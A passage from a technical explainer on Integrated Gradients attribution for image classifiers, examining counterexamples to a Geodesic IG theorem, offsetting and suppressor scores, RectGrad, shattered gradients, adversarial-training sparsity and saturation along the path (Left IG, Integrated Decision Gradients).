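The proof, in the first appendix of Salek and Enguehard's paper, starts from the claim that a geodesic always moves parallel to the gradient. If that were true, and the path never reversed, each pixel's contribution to each step would be its squared gradient times a number of constant sign. All the scores would then have the same sign, and NCC would follow. But the distance assigns a length of zero to any movement that leaves the output unchanged, so a shortest path can also move perpendicular to the gradient without getting longer. In the counterexample, the straight path moves in the direction (1, 1), while the gradient points along (2,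 −1).

The theorem assumes that a geodesic exists. If we read "geodesic" as a path that is parallel to the gradient throughout, the "if" half of the theorem holds, but there are very few such paths. For F = 2x₁ − x₂, the only such path from (0, 0) follows the line through (2, −1) and never reaches (1, 1). In general, only one such curve passes through a baseline with a non-zero gradient, and almost no photograph lies on it.

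The proof of the "only if" half makes a separate error by assuming that if a pixel's contributions add up to a positive number, none of them can be negative. This is false when a pixel's contributions partly cancel along the path. In the overshooting path, for example, each pixel gains 2 on the way out and loses 1 on the way back, for a total of 1.

The 2026 revision says that the theorem holds under mild regularity conditions. It also lists as a limitation that the distance is degenerate, so geodesics are not unique where the model is flat. Neither qualification covers the counterexample, because 2x₁ − x₂ is smooth and has no flat regions.

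Fixing the distance doesn't make the theorem true either. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) develops a path method with a related distance, based on the model's predicted probabilities. It notes that this distance can be degenerate too, and adds a penalty on ordinary distance when computing each step. Adding a similar term to Salek and Enguehard's distance makes the straight line the only geodesic in the counterexample, but its scores are still 2 and −1.

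NCC conflicts with the axioms that IG satisfies. The model is the sum of 2x₁ and −x₂. Completeness and the dummy property require x₁ to score 2 in the first part and x₂ to score −1 in the second, and linearity requires the same scores in the sum. Any attribution method that satisfies these three axioms therefore violates NCC on this model, whether or not it uses a path. Experiments could still show that Geodesic IG improves maps of photographs, but the theorem cannot explain such an improvement.

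### Negative scores as evidence against a class

NCC treats offsetting scores as a fault. In *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023) address the opposite fault, where a method hides a real conflict between inputs. They define two inputs as conflicting if one at least partly reverses the change the other causes. In a linear model, this happens whenever weight times change is positive for one input and negative for the other. By this definition, x₁ and x₂ conflict in 2x₁ − x₂, and the scores of 2 and −1 correctly show this.

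The main example is a single artificial neuron that estimates the risk of a heart attack. Chest pain raises the estimate, but pain that gets worse with breathing and movement makes a cardiac cause less likely. The neuron computes ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂), where x₁ is 1 if the patient has chest pain and x₂ is 1 if breathing and movement make it worse. The output is 0.9 when only x₁ is 1, and 0 when both are 1.

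IG from a baseline of (0, 0) gives both inputs a score of zero. At fraction α of the path, the value inside the ReLU is −0.1α, which is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero and both gradients are zero along the whole path. The two inputs cancel inside the neuron, before IG sums the gradients. A path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ gives them scores of +0.9 and −0.9.

Dejl and colleagues want attribution methods to report such conflicts in full. For this neuron, x₁ would need a score with a magnitude of at least 0.9, and x₂ would need a score of the opposite sign. NCC requires both scores to be zero because the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so no method can meet both requirements. The choice depends on whether a user wants to see only the net change in output or also the opposing evidence behind it.

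Hidden conflicts seem to be common in at least some networks. Dejl and colleagues found that on average 49% of the neurons in the multilayer perceptrons (plain, fully connected networks) they analysed took part in conflicts that gradient-based methods neglect. The share may differ in the convolutional networks that classify photographs. These conflicts also occur inside the network, and many may have little effect on its final output.

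The rule for letters and boxes, F = b(1 − x), is a similar case. When both objects are present, the letter scores +½ and the box −½. NCC would require both scores to be zero because the output is 0 for the image and for the black baseline. But removing the box changes the output from 0 to 1, so a map that satisfied NCC would give a score of zero to the object that decides the prediction.

In the retina map of Sundararajan and colleagues, an absolute-value ranking would merge a lesion's negative interior and positive rim into one important patch.

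### When cancellation signals noise

The same pair of offsetting scores can be correct for one model and misleading for another. Suppose one model is linear and computes 2x₁ − x₂, and a second model passes that result through a steep step that outputs 0 below 0.4 and 1 above 0.6. From (0, 0) to (1, 1), IG gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of −1 in both models, so both have a cancellation ratio of 3.

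In the linear model, setting x₂ back to 0 raises the output from 1 to 2, so its score of −1 reflects real evidence against the class. In the step model, setting x₂ back to 0 leaves the output at 1, so its negative score is a false positive by the removal test. Setting x₁ back to 0 lowers the output by 1, which is half of x₁'s score of 2.

Changing the path can change the scores in the step model but not in the linear model. If the path raises x₁ first and x₂ second, the linear model still gives 2 and −1. In the step model, the output reaches 1 while x₁ is rising and stays there while x₂ rises, so the scores become 1 and 0. The offsetting scores in the step model therefore come from how the straight path crosses the step.

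Kapishnikov and colleagues look for this kind of dependence using closed paths, which start at an image, pass through random points and return to the same image. Completeness guarantees that the scores for the round trip add up to zero, but each pixel's own score may still be non-zero. Kapishnikov and colleagues define the true attribution as the average over all possible paths. Every closed path has a reverse that exactly offsets it, so each pixel's true score is zero, and they treat any non-zero score as noise.

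A linear model passes this test with a score of zero for every pixel on every round trip, but the product x₁ · x₂ fails it. On the round trip from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1) and straight back, x₁ scores −0.5 and x₂ scores +0.5. A non-zero remainder means that the pixel's share of the output depends on the path, so part of its score may reflect the choice of path. It doesn't mean that the pixel is unimportant, since both pixels matter to the product.

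A high cancellation ratio suggests noise only if other checks support that reading. Offsetting scores are suspect if they change a lot between reasonable paths, or if removing the negatively scored pixels doesn't raise the output. The removal check has known weaknesses on photographs.

The ratio can be extreme even when every score is correct. For example, if a linear model has 50,176 weights, each randomly set to +0.001 or −0.001, and every pixel goes from 0 to 1, the ratio is typically about 224.

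## Why do unimportant pixels have non-zero gradients?

Almost every pixel has some effect on a trained image network's output. The network is nonlinear, but in this respect it resembles a linear model with a small weight on every pixel.

### Almost every pixel can affect the output

The dummy property gives a pixel a score of zero if F does not depend on it, but a deep network's output depends on almost every pixel. Each convolutional layer mixes a pixel with its neighbours, and the last layers combine every position in the image, so a change in one corner can affect the class score through many paths.

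Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, write the gradient of a ReLU network as a sum over routes from the input to the output. Each route passes through one neuron in each layer and contributes the product of the weights along it if all its neurons are active, meaning that their outputs are above zero. In a fully connected network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, half of them active, each pixel has 50¹⁰ active routes to the output, or about 10¹⁷. The pixel's gradient is zero only if the products for all these routes sum to exactly zero.

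A pixel can still have a zero gradient in a particular photograph, for instance if every first-layer neuron connected to it is inactive. But its IG score may not be zero, because those neurons may be active in the dimmer images along the path. With a black baseline, only black pixels are guaranteed a score of zero in such a network.

This explains why gradients are rarely zero, but not why the gradients of unimportant pixels are large enough to make attribution maps look scattered. If a background pixel's gradient were a million times smaller than that of a pixel on the object, it would be invisible on the map.

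### Features that pass through unfiltered

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, propose that networks don't filter out irrelevant features. A ReLU lets any positive value through, whether or not it matters for the class. A convolutional network also applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter that detects edges responds to the branch as readily as to the bird. The gradient of the class score then passes back to the pixels through every active ReLU, including those that responded to the branch.

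Kim and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. They outlined the objects in 100 correctly classified images, switched off neurons inside the network at either background or object positions, and measured the difference between the correct class's logit and the next highest. Switching off object neurons reduced this difference more, so the object mattered more to the decision. Yet in pictures of the activations, background neurons seemed to be active about as often as object neurons. Kim and colleagues judged this by eye and left the counting to future work.

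In another experiment, they replaced the top left corner of every training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random values and trained a new network. Its accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 74.6% without the patch. The gradients on the patch were clearly non-zero, although the patch was unrelated to the class. In the version of the test that Kim and colleagues used to compare methods, IG also assigned substantial absolute attribution to the patch.

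They conclude that the maps are untruthful, but the experiment doesn't establish that. They compared the methods using the same patch in every image. A patch that never changes can't help the network tell classes apart, but training on it doesn't push the network to ignore changes there either. If altering the patch would change the logits, the non-zero gradients describe the network correctly and are false positives only in the statistical sense.

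### How RectGrad blocks them

Kim and colleagues turned their hypothesis into a method called Rectified Gradient, or RectGrad. Ordinary backpropagation passes a gradient R back through a ReLU whenever the neuron's activation a is positive. RectGrad passes it back only if the product of the two exceeds a threshold τ:

$$R_i^{(l)} = \begin{cases} R_i^{(l+1)} & \text{if } a_i^{(l)}\, R_i^{(l+1)} > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

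Here l is the layer and i is the neuron within it. The product is roughly the neuron's contribution to the logit. The threshold for each layer is a chosen percentile of that layer's products. Kim and colleagues used the 98th percentile in most of their comparisons, so only about 2% of the neurons in each layer passed the gradient on. At the image, RectGrad multiplies the gradient that reaches each pixel by the pixel's value and drops any negative results.

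Kim and colleagues illustrate the rule with the function a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ and activations of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which give contributions of 3, 20, −100 and 0. If the threshold lets only one neuron through, it is a₂. The neuron a₃ has by far the largest effect, but RectGrad blocks it because the effect is negative. They chose this deliberately, reasoning that a network picks the class with the largest logit. As a result, the map leaves out evidence against the class, and the scores no longer satisfy completeness.

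The blocking has to happen in every layer. Kim and colleagues traced the gradient backwards through Inception v4, a deeper network trained on ImageNet. Irrelevant regions had fairly small gradients near the output, but repeated multiplication made them larger on the way to the pixels. Hiding the lowest 95% of scores in the finished maps of other methods did not remove the background noise, because by then some of it was in the top 5%.

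Raising RectGrad's threshold percentile from 20 to 80 barely changed its maps. Kim and colleagues suspect this is because most neurons are inactive, which keeps the threshold at about zero. If so, networks filter out most features, but not by relevance.

RectGrad's maps look much cleaner, but its lead over IG depends on the test. Lower scores are better in both tests described here. In ROAR, which removes the highest-ranked pixels and retrains the network, RectGrad scored 0.539, IG 0.543 and a random ranking 0.556. The gap was wider when Kim and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked pixels instead, with scores of 0.338, 0.419 and 0.444. A weakness of both tests is that they retrain the network.

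### Shattered gradients

A pixel's gradient can also be erratic, switching between positive and negative after a tiny change to the image. Balduzzi and colleagues studied this in untrained networks with random weights and 200 neurons per layer, which took a single number as input. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, nearby inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

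These gradients are called shattered, and they arise because different inputs open different routes through the network. Two typical inputs each activate half the neurons in a layer, but only a quarter of the layer's neurons are active for both. A route that is open for one input therefore has a one-in-two chance, at each layer, of staying open for the other. As a result, the correlation between the two inputs' gradients falls to 1/2ᴸ after L layers, or about 0.001 for ten layers.

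Skip connections slow this fall in correlation. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which provides a route around the layer that is open for every input. With skip connections alone, the correlation falls as (3/4)ᴸ, where L is the number of layers, and is still 0.056 after ten layers. Networks with skip connections, called residual networks, usually also have batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values across a batch of images. The correlation then falls only about as fast as 1/√L. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a typical correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's own contribution is scaled down to a tenth.

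The white-noise theorem compares the gradients of one neuron at two different inputs, so it doesn't describe the speckle on an attribution map, which is a difference between neighbouring pixels in one image. The theorem also applies only before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. Myana and colleagues nevertheless list shattering among the causes of irregular gradients in standard deep networks. They found IG noisy on networks including ResNet-101, which has skip connections throughout, so these connections don't eliminate the noise. IG averages the gradients over many images, and how much of the erratic part remains depends on how strongly the gradients correlate along the path.

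### Unbalanced gradient flow in transformers

Transformers also have skip connections, and their gradients may have another problem. *LibraGrad* (2024) traces poor attributions in vision transformers to an imbalance in how gradients flow back through the network. Myana and colleagues describe its remedy as a correction to the gradient computation that other attribution methods can use.

On MLP-Mixer-L, a network that processes an image in patches but has no attention layers, the correction raised the score of gradient × input from 60.4 to 76.9, on a measure where a random ranking gets 49.9 and uncorrected IG gets 63.8. This suggests that some of the noise arises in the backward calculation and doesn't reflect the pixels the network relies on. But the result is for gradient × input on a network that isn't a transformer, so it doesn't show how much of IG's noise on transformers has this cause.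 Myana and colleagues also warn that maps from a modified backward calculation need careful interpretation. Such maps no longer use the network's exact gradients, which IG's guarantees require.

### Suppressor pixels

Suppressor pixels carry no information about the class, but they can have large gradients because the network uses them to remove noise from other pixels. In the earlier example, x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = noise and F = x₁ − x₂. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, then x₁ is 4, x₂ is 3 and F is 1. The gradients are 1 and −1 everywhere, so with a baseline of zero, IG gives x₁ a score of 4 and x₂ a score of −3.

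The absolute scores add up to 7 for an output of 1. If the noise were 30, the scores would be 31 and −30, for the same signal and prediction. The signs can also swap, because many networks take pixel values shifted to average zero, so the noise can be negative. If it is −3, x₁ is −2 and x₂ is −3, and their scores are −2 and +3. The pixel that contains the signal then appears to count against the class, and the pixel that contains only noise gets all the positive score.

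Lighting could produce such a pair in a photograph. The brightness of a pixel on the object depends on the object's shade and the light in the room, while a pixel on a bare wall varies only with the light. A network can estimate the shade better by subtracting the wall pixel from the object pixel, but the wall pixel then gets a large attribution in every photograph with strong light.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what many attribution methods do in a more general version of the example. Both pixels contain random noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c, and only x₁ contains the signal. The most accurate classifier possible is linear, with the weights

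$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\, c\, \frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

where α is a positive scaling factor. The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noise in the two pixels is uncorrelated. It can also be the larger of the two weights. If the noise in x₁ is three times as strong as in x₂ and c is 0.8, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times the size of the other. Looking only at the top of the ranking is therefore no protection.

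Wilming and colleagues' formula for IG contains squared pixel values, which don't follow from the definition of IG. For a linear model, the score is the weight times the change from the baseline. Their conclusion still holds, because that product is non-zero whenever c is non-zero and the suppressor differs from its baseline value.

Like IG, plain gradients give the suppressor a non-zero score. So do SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods that can explain any kind of model. Pixel flipping, the idea behind deletion tests, also counts the suppressor as important, because the model gets worse without it. The methods that gave it a score of exactly zero all used statistics of the training data, such as the covariance between pixels, which a model's gradients don't contain. For example, you can't tell from F = x₁ − x₂ alone which of the two pixels holds the signal.

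*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), an earlier paper by Wilming and others, introduced a benchmark with 64 inputs on which many popular methods did poorly. Both works use linear models and artificial data, so they don't show how common suppressors are in photographs. Wilming and colleagues also don't expect real suppressors to be completely free of class information.

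The suppressor's score correctly describes what the model computes. Setting x₂ to zero in the first example raises the output from 1 to 4, as the score of −3 implies. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) discusses other uses of a map, such as checking whether a model is wrong. An expert who sees a high score on an unexpected feature can't conclude that the model is wrong, because the model may only be removing that feature's influence from other inputs.

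### Correcting the gradients with patterns

Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020), in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*, tried to keep suppressors out of IG maps by adding information from the data. They borrowed the idea from an earlier method, PatternAttribution, which multiplies each weight by a number called a pattern before the gradient travels back through the network. In a linear model, the pattern of input i is its covariance with the output y, scaled by the weights:

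$$p_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, y)}{\sum_j w_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, y)}$$

An input that doesn't vary with the output has a pattern of zero, so multiplying its weight by the pattern makes its modified gradient zero. Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients (PGIG) averages these modified gradients along the same straight path as IG. For a linear model, each PGIG score is the IG score multiplied by the pattern.

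In the suppressor example, the patterns are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so PGIG changes IG's scores from 4 and −3 to 4 and 0. This removes the suppressor from the map, but the scores now add up to 4 while the output is 1, so PGIG does not satisfy completeness. The remaining score is also still mostly noise, which IG's negative score had offset.

Schwarzenberg and Castle tested the methods on a small network that combines this kind of noise with the function that rises to 1 and then stays flat. IG gave x₁ sensible scores even on the flat part, but it also gave large scores to x₂. PatternAttribution avoided giving x₂ large scores but failed on the flat part, where the gradient is zero. PGIG gave x₁ sensible scores on the flat part and also avoided giving x₂ large scores.

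Schwarzenberg and Castle also ran a deletion test on VGG-16, a convolutional network, removing the 100 highest-scoring patches from each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The network's confidence fell faster with PGIG's ranking than with those of nine other methods. IG did about as well as gradient × input, and only plain gradients and a random order did worse. Removal tests count a suppressor as important, so this result is not evidence that PGIG succeeds by ignoring suppressors. They also note that the test is disputed.

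### Adversarial training and sparser maps

If part of the scatter comes from the network, training the network differently should change the map. The best-studied way to do this is adversarial training, which protects a network against adversarial examples, images altered almost invisibly to cause a wrong prediction. At each training step, an algorithm searches for the most harmful alteration that changes no pixel's value by more than a small amount ε, and the network trains on the altered image.

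Such attacks exploit the small, widespread gradients that make a map diffuse. Suppose each of an image's 50,176 pixels has a gradient of 0.001 or −0.001. If the gradients stay the same, changing every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that lowers the output reduces it by about 0.5. In general, changing each pixel by ε can move the output by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Training against the attack therefore reduces that sum, and one way for the model to do this without losing much accuracy is to stop responding to pixels that contribute little to it.

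*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of this for single-layer networks. It measures a pixel's strength by how closely the pixel's value follows the class label. Under some independence assumptions about the pixels, a training step on average shrinks the weights of pixels whose strength is below ε, with weaker pixels' weights shrinking faster. A pixel with zero weight in such a network has an IG score of zero, so the map becomes sparser as the weights do.

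They then trained deeper networks on three collections of small images and measured the maps with the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the absolute attribution. For comparison, they trained other networks with L1 regularization, which penalizes large weights directly. The table shows the changes relative to ordinary training.

| Images | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, L1 regularization | Accuracy lost |
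|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |

Adversarial training made the IG maps sparser on all three datasets, though the average gains were modest on a scale from 0 to 1. L1 regularization increased sparsity much less, so penalizing the weights is a poor way to get a sparse map from a deep network. This is consistent with the idea that each pixel has many routes to the output, so it can lose most of its connections and still affect the result.

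*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, using a close variant of adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and ε shrinks, training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that minimizes a combination of complexity and the average sum of absolute gradients. In experiments with residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, larger values of ε produced sparser gradients. On CIFAR-10, a small ε made the gradients sparser and kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training.

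Whether adversarial training makes gradients sparser depends on the type of attack. Lunk and colleagues found no increase in one standard measure of sparsity when they limited the overall Euclidean size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. Under the Euclidean limit, the relevant quantity is the square root of the sum of squared gradients. This is the same for 50,176 gradients of 0.001 as for a single gradient of 0.224, so training does not favor the sparse version. With a limit on each pixel, the relevant quantity is the sum of the gradients' absolute values, which is 224 times as large for the diffuse gradients as for the single one.

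Lunk and colleagues studied only plain gradients at the photograph itself and left IG to future work. The direct evidence about IG comes from Chalasani and colleagues, who kept the attribution method the same and changed only the training, so the difference in sparsity must be due to the networks.

The scattered scores of an ordinary network may be correct. Chalasani and colleagues cite research suggesting that ordinary training makes networks rely heavily on features that predict the class well but that an attacker can easily reverse. If a network uses thousands of weak pixels in this way, a correct map must be diffuse.

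## How much noise comes from the part of the path where the output barely changes?

An IG map depends on both the network and the images at which the gradients are computed. On many photographs, the class score rises quickly near the baseline and then stays almost level. Most of the evenly spaced images on the path then fall in this level part, called the saturated stretch, and each gets the same weight as an image from the part where the score rises.

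### Why IG was meant to solve saturation

Plain gradients miss important pixels where the output is flat, a condition usually called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) developed IG as a remedy in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*. In one of their examples, GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "reflex camera" with probability 0.9938. The pixels with the largest gradients were mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966, so the network could classify the image without them.

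They then dimmed 30 random ImageNet photographs to every brightness from black to full and recorded the probability of the top class. The probability levelled off in all 30, and in most of them it did so by the time the image reached about a fifth of full brightness. The logits and the activations of inner layers levelled off too, so softmax was not the only cause.

The gradients were large and lay on the camera in dim versions of the camera photograph, but they were close to zero in bright versions, where the area above the camera gained importance. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that the early gradients mainly drove the prediction. If that pattern were general, a sum along the path would consist mostly of informative gradients. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still presents integration along the path as the way to reduce saturation effects, but adds that the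 result depends on the baseline and the path.

### How a level output can go with large scores

IG also adds up the gradients from the saturated part of the path, which can be large if the pixels' contributions cancel out at each step. In a photograph that Kapishnikov and colleagues examined, the output hardly changed after the first 30% of the path, but the gradient stayed large.

A model with two pixels shows the effect on the scores. Let both pixels go from 0 to 1, and let

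$$F = \min\big(1,\; 2.5(x_1 + x_2)\big) + 2(x_1 - x_2)$$

The two pixels have equal values along the whole straight path, so the second term is zero throughout. The output rises from 0 to 1 over the first fifth of the path and then stays at 1. The first fifth contributes 0.9 to the first pixel's score and 0.1 to the second's. The remaining four fifths, where the output is flat, add 1.6 and −1.6, so the final scores are 2.5 and −1.5.

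In this model, the scores from the level part reflect a real effect. Setting x₂ back to 0 raises the output from 1 to 3, so x₂ counts against the class. The output is level only when both pixels brighten together. For a real network, we need an experiment to find out whether the late gradients reflect effects like this or are merely erratic.

### Splitting the path at 90% of the change

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much each part of the path adds to the map. They split the path at the first point where the output passes 90% of its total change:

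$$\alpha^* = \inf\big\{\alpha : F(x' + \alpha(x - x')) > F(x') + 0.9\,(F(x) - F(x'))\big\}$$

Left IG integrates from 0 to α\*, and Right IG from α\* to 1. For every pixel, the two scores add up to the ordinary IG score. Completeness holds for each part separately, so the Left IG scores sum to 90% of the change in output and the Right IG scores sum to the remaining 10%.

They used 2,500 photographs from ImageNet's validation set and three convolutional networks, and explained the logit of the correct class with 200 steps. The baseline was zero, which appears as grey in their example, presumably because the networks take pixel values shifted to average zero.

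The table gives averages over the photographs. Cosine similarity compares the patterns of two maps regardless of their overall magnitude. It is 1 for proportional maps and 0 for unrelated ones.

| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the split on the path | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Sum of absolute scores, Right IG ÷ Left IG | 2.54 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Cosine similarity, Left IG and Right IG | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
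| Cosine similarity, Left IG and full IG | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity, Right IG and full IG | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

On Inception-v3, the logit completes 90% of its change in the first 28% of the path. The remaining 72% has about two and a half times as much absolute attribution as the first part, and the full map resembles the later part's map much more closely than the earlier part's. The ratio is almost the same, 2.48, for the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squared scores). Individual gradients are largest where the logit rises, but the later part has more total attribution because it is longer. Even when Miglani and colleagues moved the split to 99% of the change, the later part still had 1.60 times the absolute attribution of the earlier part on Inception-v3 and 1.07 times on ResNet-50, though the ratio fell to 0.80 on VGG-19.

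These ratios probably overstate the imbalance in a typical photograph, because averaging ratios gives extra weight to large ones. For example, two photographs with ratios of 4 and ¼ average more than 2, although neither part is larger overall. A photograph with cosine similarities close to the Inception-v3 averages would have a Euclidean ratio of roughly 1.5 to 2, so the later part would still be larger.

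The output is not always level after the split. It may pass the 90% mark, overshoot its final value and fall back, all within the later part of the path. Some of Right IG's attribution may therefore come from real changes in the logit.

### How much offsetting the later part contains

With the path split at 90% of the output change, Right IG accounts for a ninth as much of the change as Left IG, but on Inception-v3 it has 2.54 times the absolute attribution. Its absolute attribution per unit of output change is therefore 2.54 × 9, or about 23, times that of Left IG. The factor is about 16 on the other two networks. With the split at 99%, it is 1.60 × 99, or about 160, on Inception-v3. Right IG's cancellation ratio is higher than Left IG's by the same factors.

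The figures also imply a minimum amount of cancellation between Right IG's positive and negative scores. Suppose a photograph raises the logit by D and has the average ratio of 2.54. Left IG's signed scores sum to 0.9D, so its absolute scores must sum to at least 0.9D. Right IG's absolute scores then sum to at least 2.29D, but its signed scores sum to only 0.1D. Its positive scores must therefore total at least 1.19D, which is more than the whole change in the logit. Its negative scores must total at least 1.09D in size, which cancels more than 90% of the positive total.

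The real amounts may be far larger, because the published ratios don't show how much the scores within Left IG offset each other.

### Is the later part less faithful?

Miglani and colleagues describe the Right IG maps as visibly noisier, and they tested both parts for faithfulness and stability. To measure faithfulness, they set pixels to zero in steps of 10%, once starting with the highest-scoring pixels and once with the lowest, and calculated the area between the two output curves. A larger area is better, and a random ranking should give about zero. To measure stability, they altered each photograph slightly at random ten times and recorded the largest change in the map, relative to the map's size. A smaller change is better.

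| | Left IG | Right IG | Full IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| Faithfulness, ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.146 |
| Faithfulness, VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.128 |
| Change under small alterations, Inception-v3 | 0.534 | 0.671 | 0.571 |
| Change under small alterations, ResNet-50 | 0.771 | 0.915 | 0.807 |
| Change under small alterations, VGG-19 | 0.597 | 0.896 | 0.712 |

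Left IG does a little better than full IG in every row. Leaving out the later part of the path, which supplies most of the attribution, raises faithfulness by 11% to 17% and makes the maps 5% to 16% more stable, so most of the instability remains. Right IG scores just over half as much as Left IG on faithfulness, which still puts its ranking well above random, so the later part is noisier but carries some information about which pixels matter.

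The faithfulness test has the usual weakness of removal tests. The stability test does not remove pixels, but a method that produced the same map for every photograph would pass it.

### Logits or probabilities

Miglani and colleagues found substantial late gradients, whereas those in the camera example were almost zero. At least part of the difference comes from the choice of output. The camera example used the probability, and Miglani and colleagues used the logit. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive how the two gradients are related. If z stands for the logits and p for the probabilities, the gradient for class c is

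$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

With two classes, the gradient of the softmax probability p equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the gradients of the two logits. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.001 when p is 0.001. Using the probability as the output therefore gives most weight to images on the path where p is near 0.5, and little to those where p is close to 0 or 1.

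Softmax shrinks the gradients on the saturated stretch only if the probability levels off near 1. If it levels off at 0.5, softmax multiplies the gradient at every image on the stretch by the largest possible factor, which amplifies the late gradients relative to the rest. Miglani and colleagues point out both possibilities, but they measured only logits.

Softmax also removes effects that all classes share. If brightening a pixel raises every logit by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, so the pixel's probability gradient is zero even though its logit gradient may be large. A logit map can therefore highlight pixels that don't favour any class over another. Lerma and Lucas add that two networks with identical probabilities can have very different logit maps.

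They recommend using probabilities for IG because its path includes images on which the probability is not yet saturated. Their argument is mathematical, and their example maps come from Grad-CAM and two related methods, not from IG. They also suggest using the log probability. Its gradient lacks the leading factor p, so with two classes the weight is 1 − p, which reduces the contribution of images where p is close to 1 but keeps the contribution of those near the baseline.

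In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) identify the choice of output as a common confounding factor in comparisons of attribution methods. Miglani and colleagues' ratios should therefore not be applied to probability maps without a new measurement.

### Weighting each step by the change in output

Left IG treats the steps on either side of the split as all or nothing. Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, replace the cut with a gradual weight, the rate g′(α) at which the output changes at each point of the path:

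$$\mathrm{IDG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\; g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha$$

Steps where the output doesn't change have a weight of zero, so they add nothing to the map, however large their gradients are. Walker and colleagues propose a new axiom that requires such steps to add nothing.

The Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG) paper claims that the method keeps IG's axioms, including completeness and linearity, as long as the model's output never decreases along the path. The one-input model f(x) = x is a counterexample. When x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises by 2, so completeness requires a score of 2, but IDG gives 4. Doubling the model to 2x should double the score to 8, but IDG gives 16 because its formula multiplies two derivatives of the output. The paper's proof changes the variable of integration from the position on the path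 to the output. The resulting integral is not a path integral, because it lacks a factor for how fast each pixel changes with the output. Rescaling the scores could restore the correct total but not linearity.

Another problem is that at any step along the path where the output falls, the weight is negative and reverses the sign of every pixel's contribution.

IDG can also discard real effects. In the two-pixel model, it gives x₁ a score of 4.5 and x₂ a score of 0.5. IDG removes the offsetting scores from the level part of the path, but x₂ now appears to support the class, even though removing x₂ raises the output from 1 to 3.

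To compute IDG accurately, Walker and colleagues first measure the output at 50 evenly spaced images along the path, then place 50 gradient computations mainly where the output grows. In one example, 31 of the 50 fall in the first fifth of the path. The researchers compared the methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with three networks, using one deletion test and three kinds of insertion test. In all twelve comparisons, IDG came first and Left IG beat ordinary IG. On ResNet-101, the deletion scores (lower is better) were 0.181 for IG, 0.148 for Left IG and 0.108 for IDG. These results confirm the advantage of Left IG on different networks, though again only in tests that remove or reveal pixels.

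Step placement explains part of the gain. In a separate comparison on ResNet-101, Walker and colleagues combined each method with each way of placing the steps.

| | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| IG, even steps | 0.513 | 0.167 |
| IG, adaptive steps | 0.532 | 0.146 |
| IDG, even steps | 0.546 | 0.135 |
| IDG, adaptive steps | 0.586 | 0.110 |

The weights alone account for somewhat less than half of the total improvement in insertion and somewhat more than half in deletion. Walker and colleagues credit the weights with solving saturation, since IDG with even steps beats IG with adaptive ones. But adaptive steps also remove some of the saturated stretch from ordinary IG. As they describe the algorithm, each segment gets a number of gradient computations proportional to its growth in output, rounded to a whole number, so segments with almost no growth get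 none.

### Damping the gradients near the baseline

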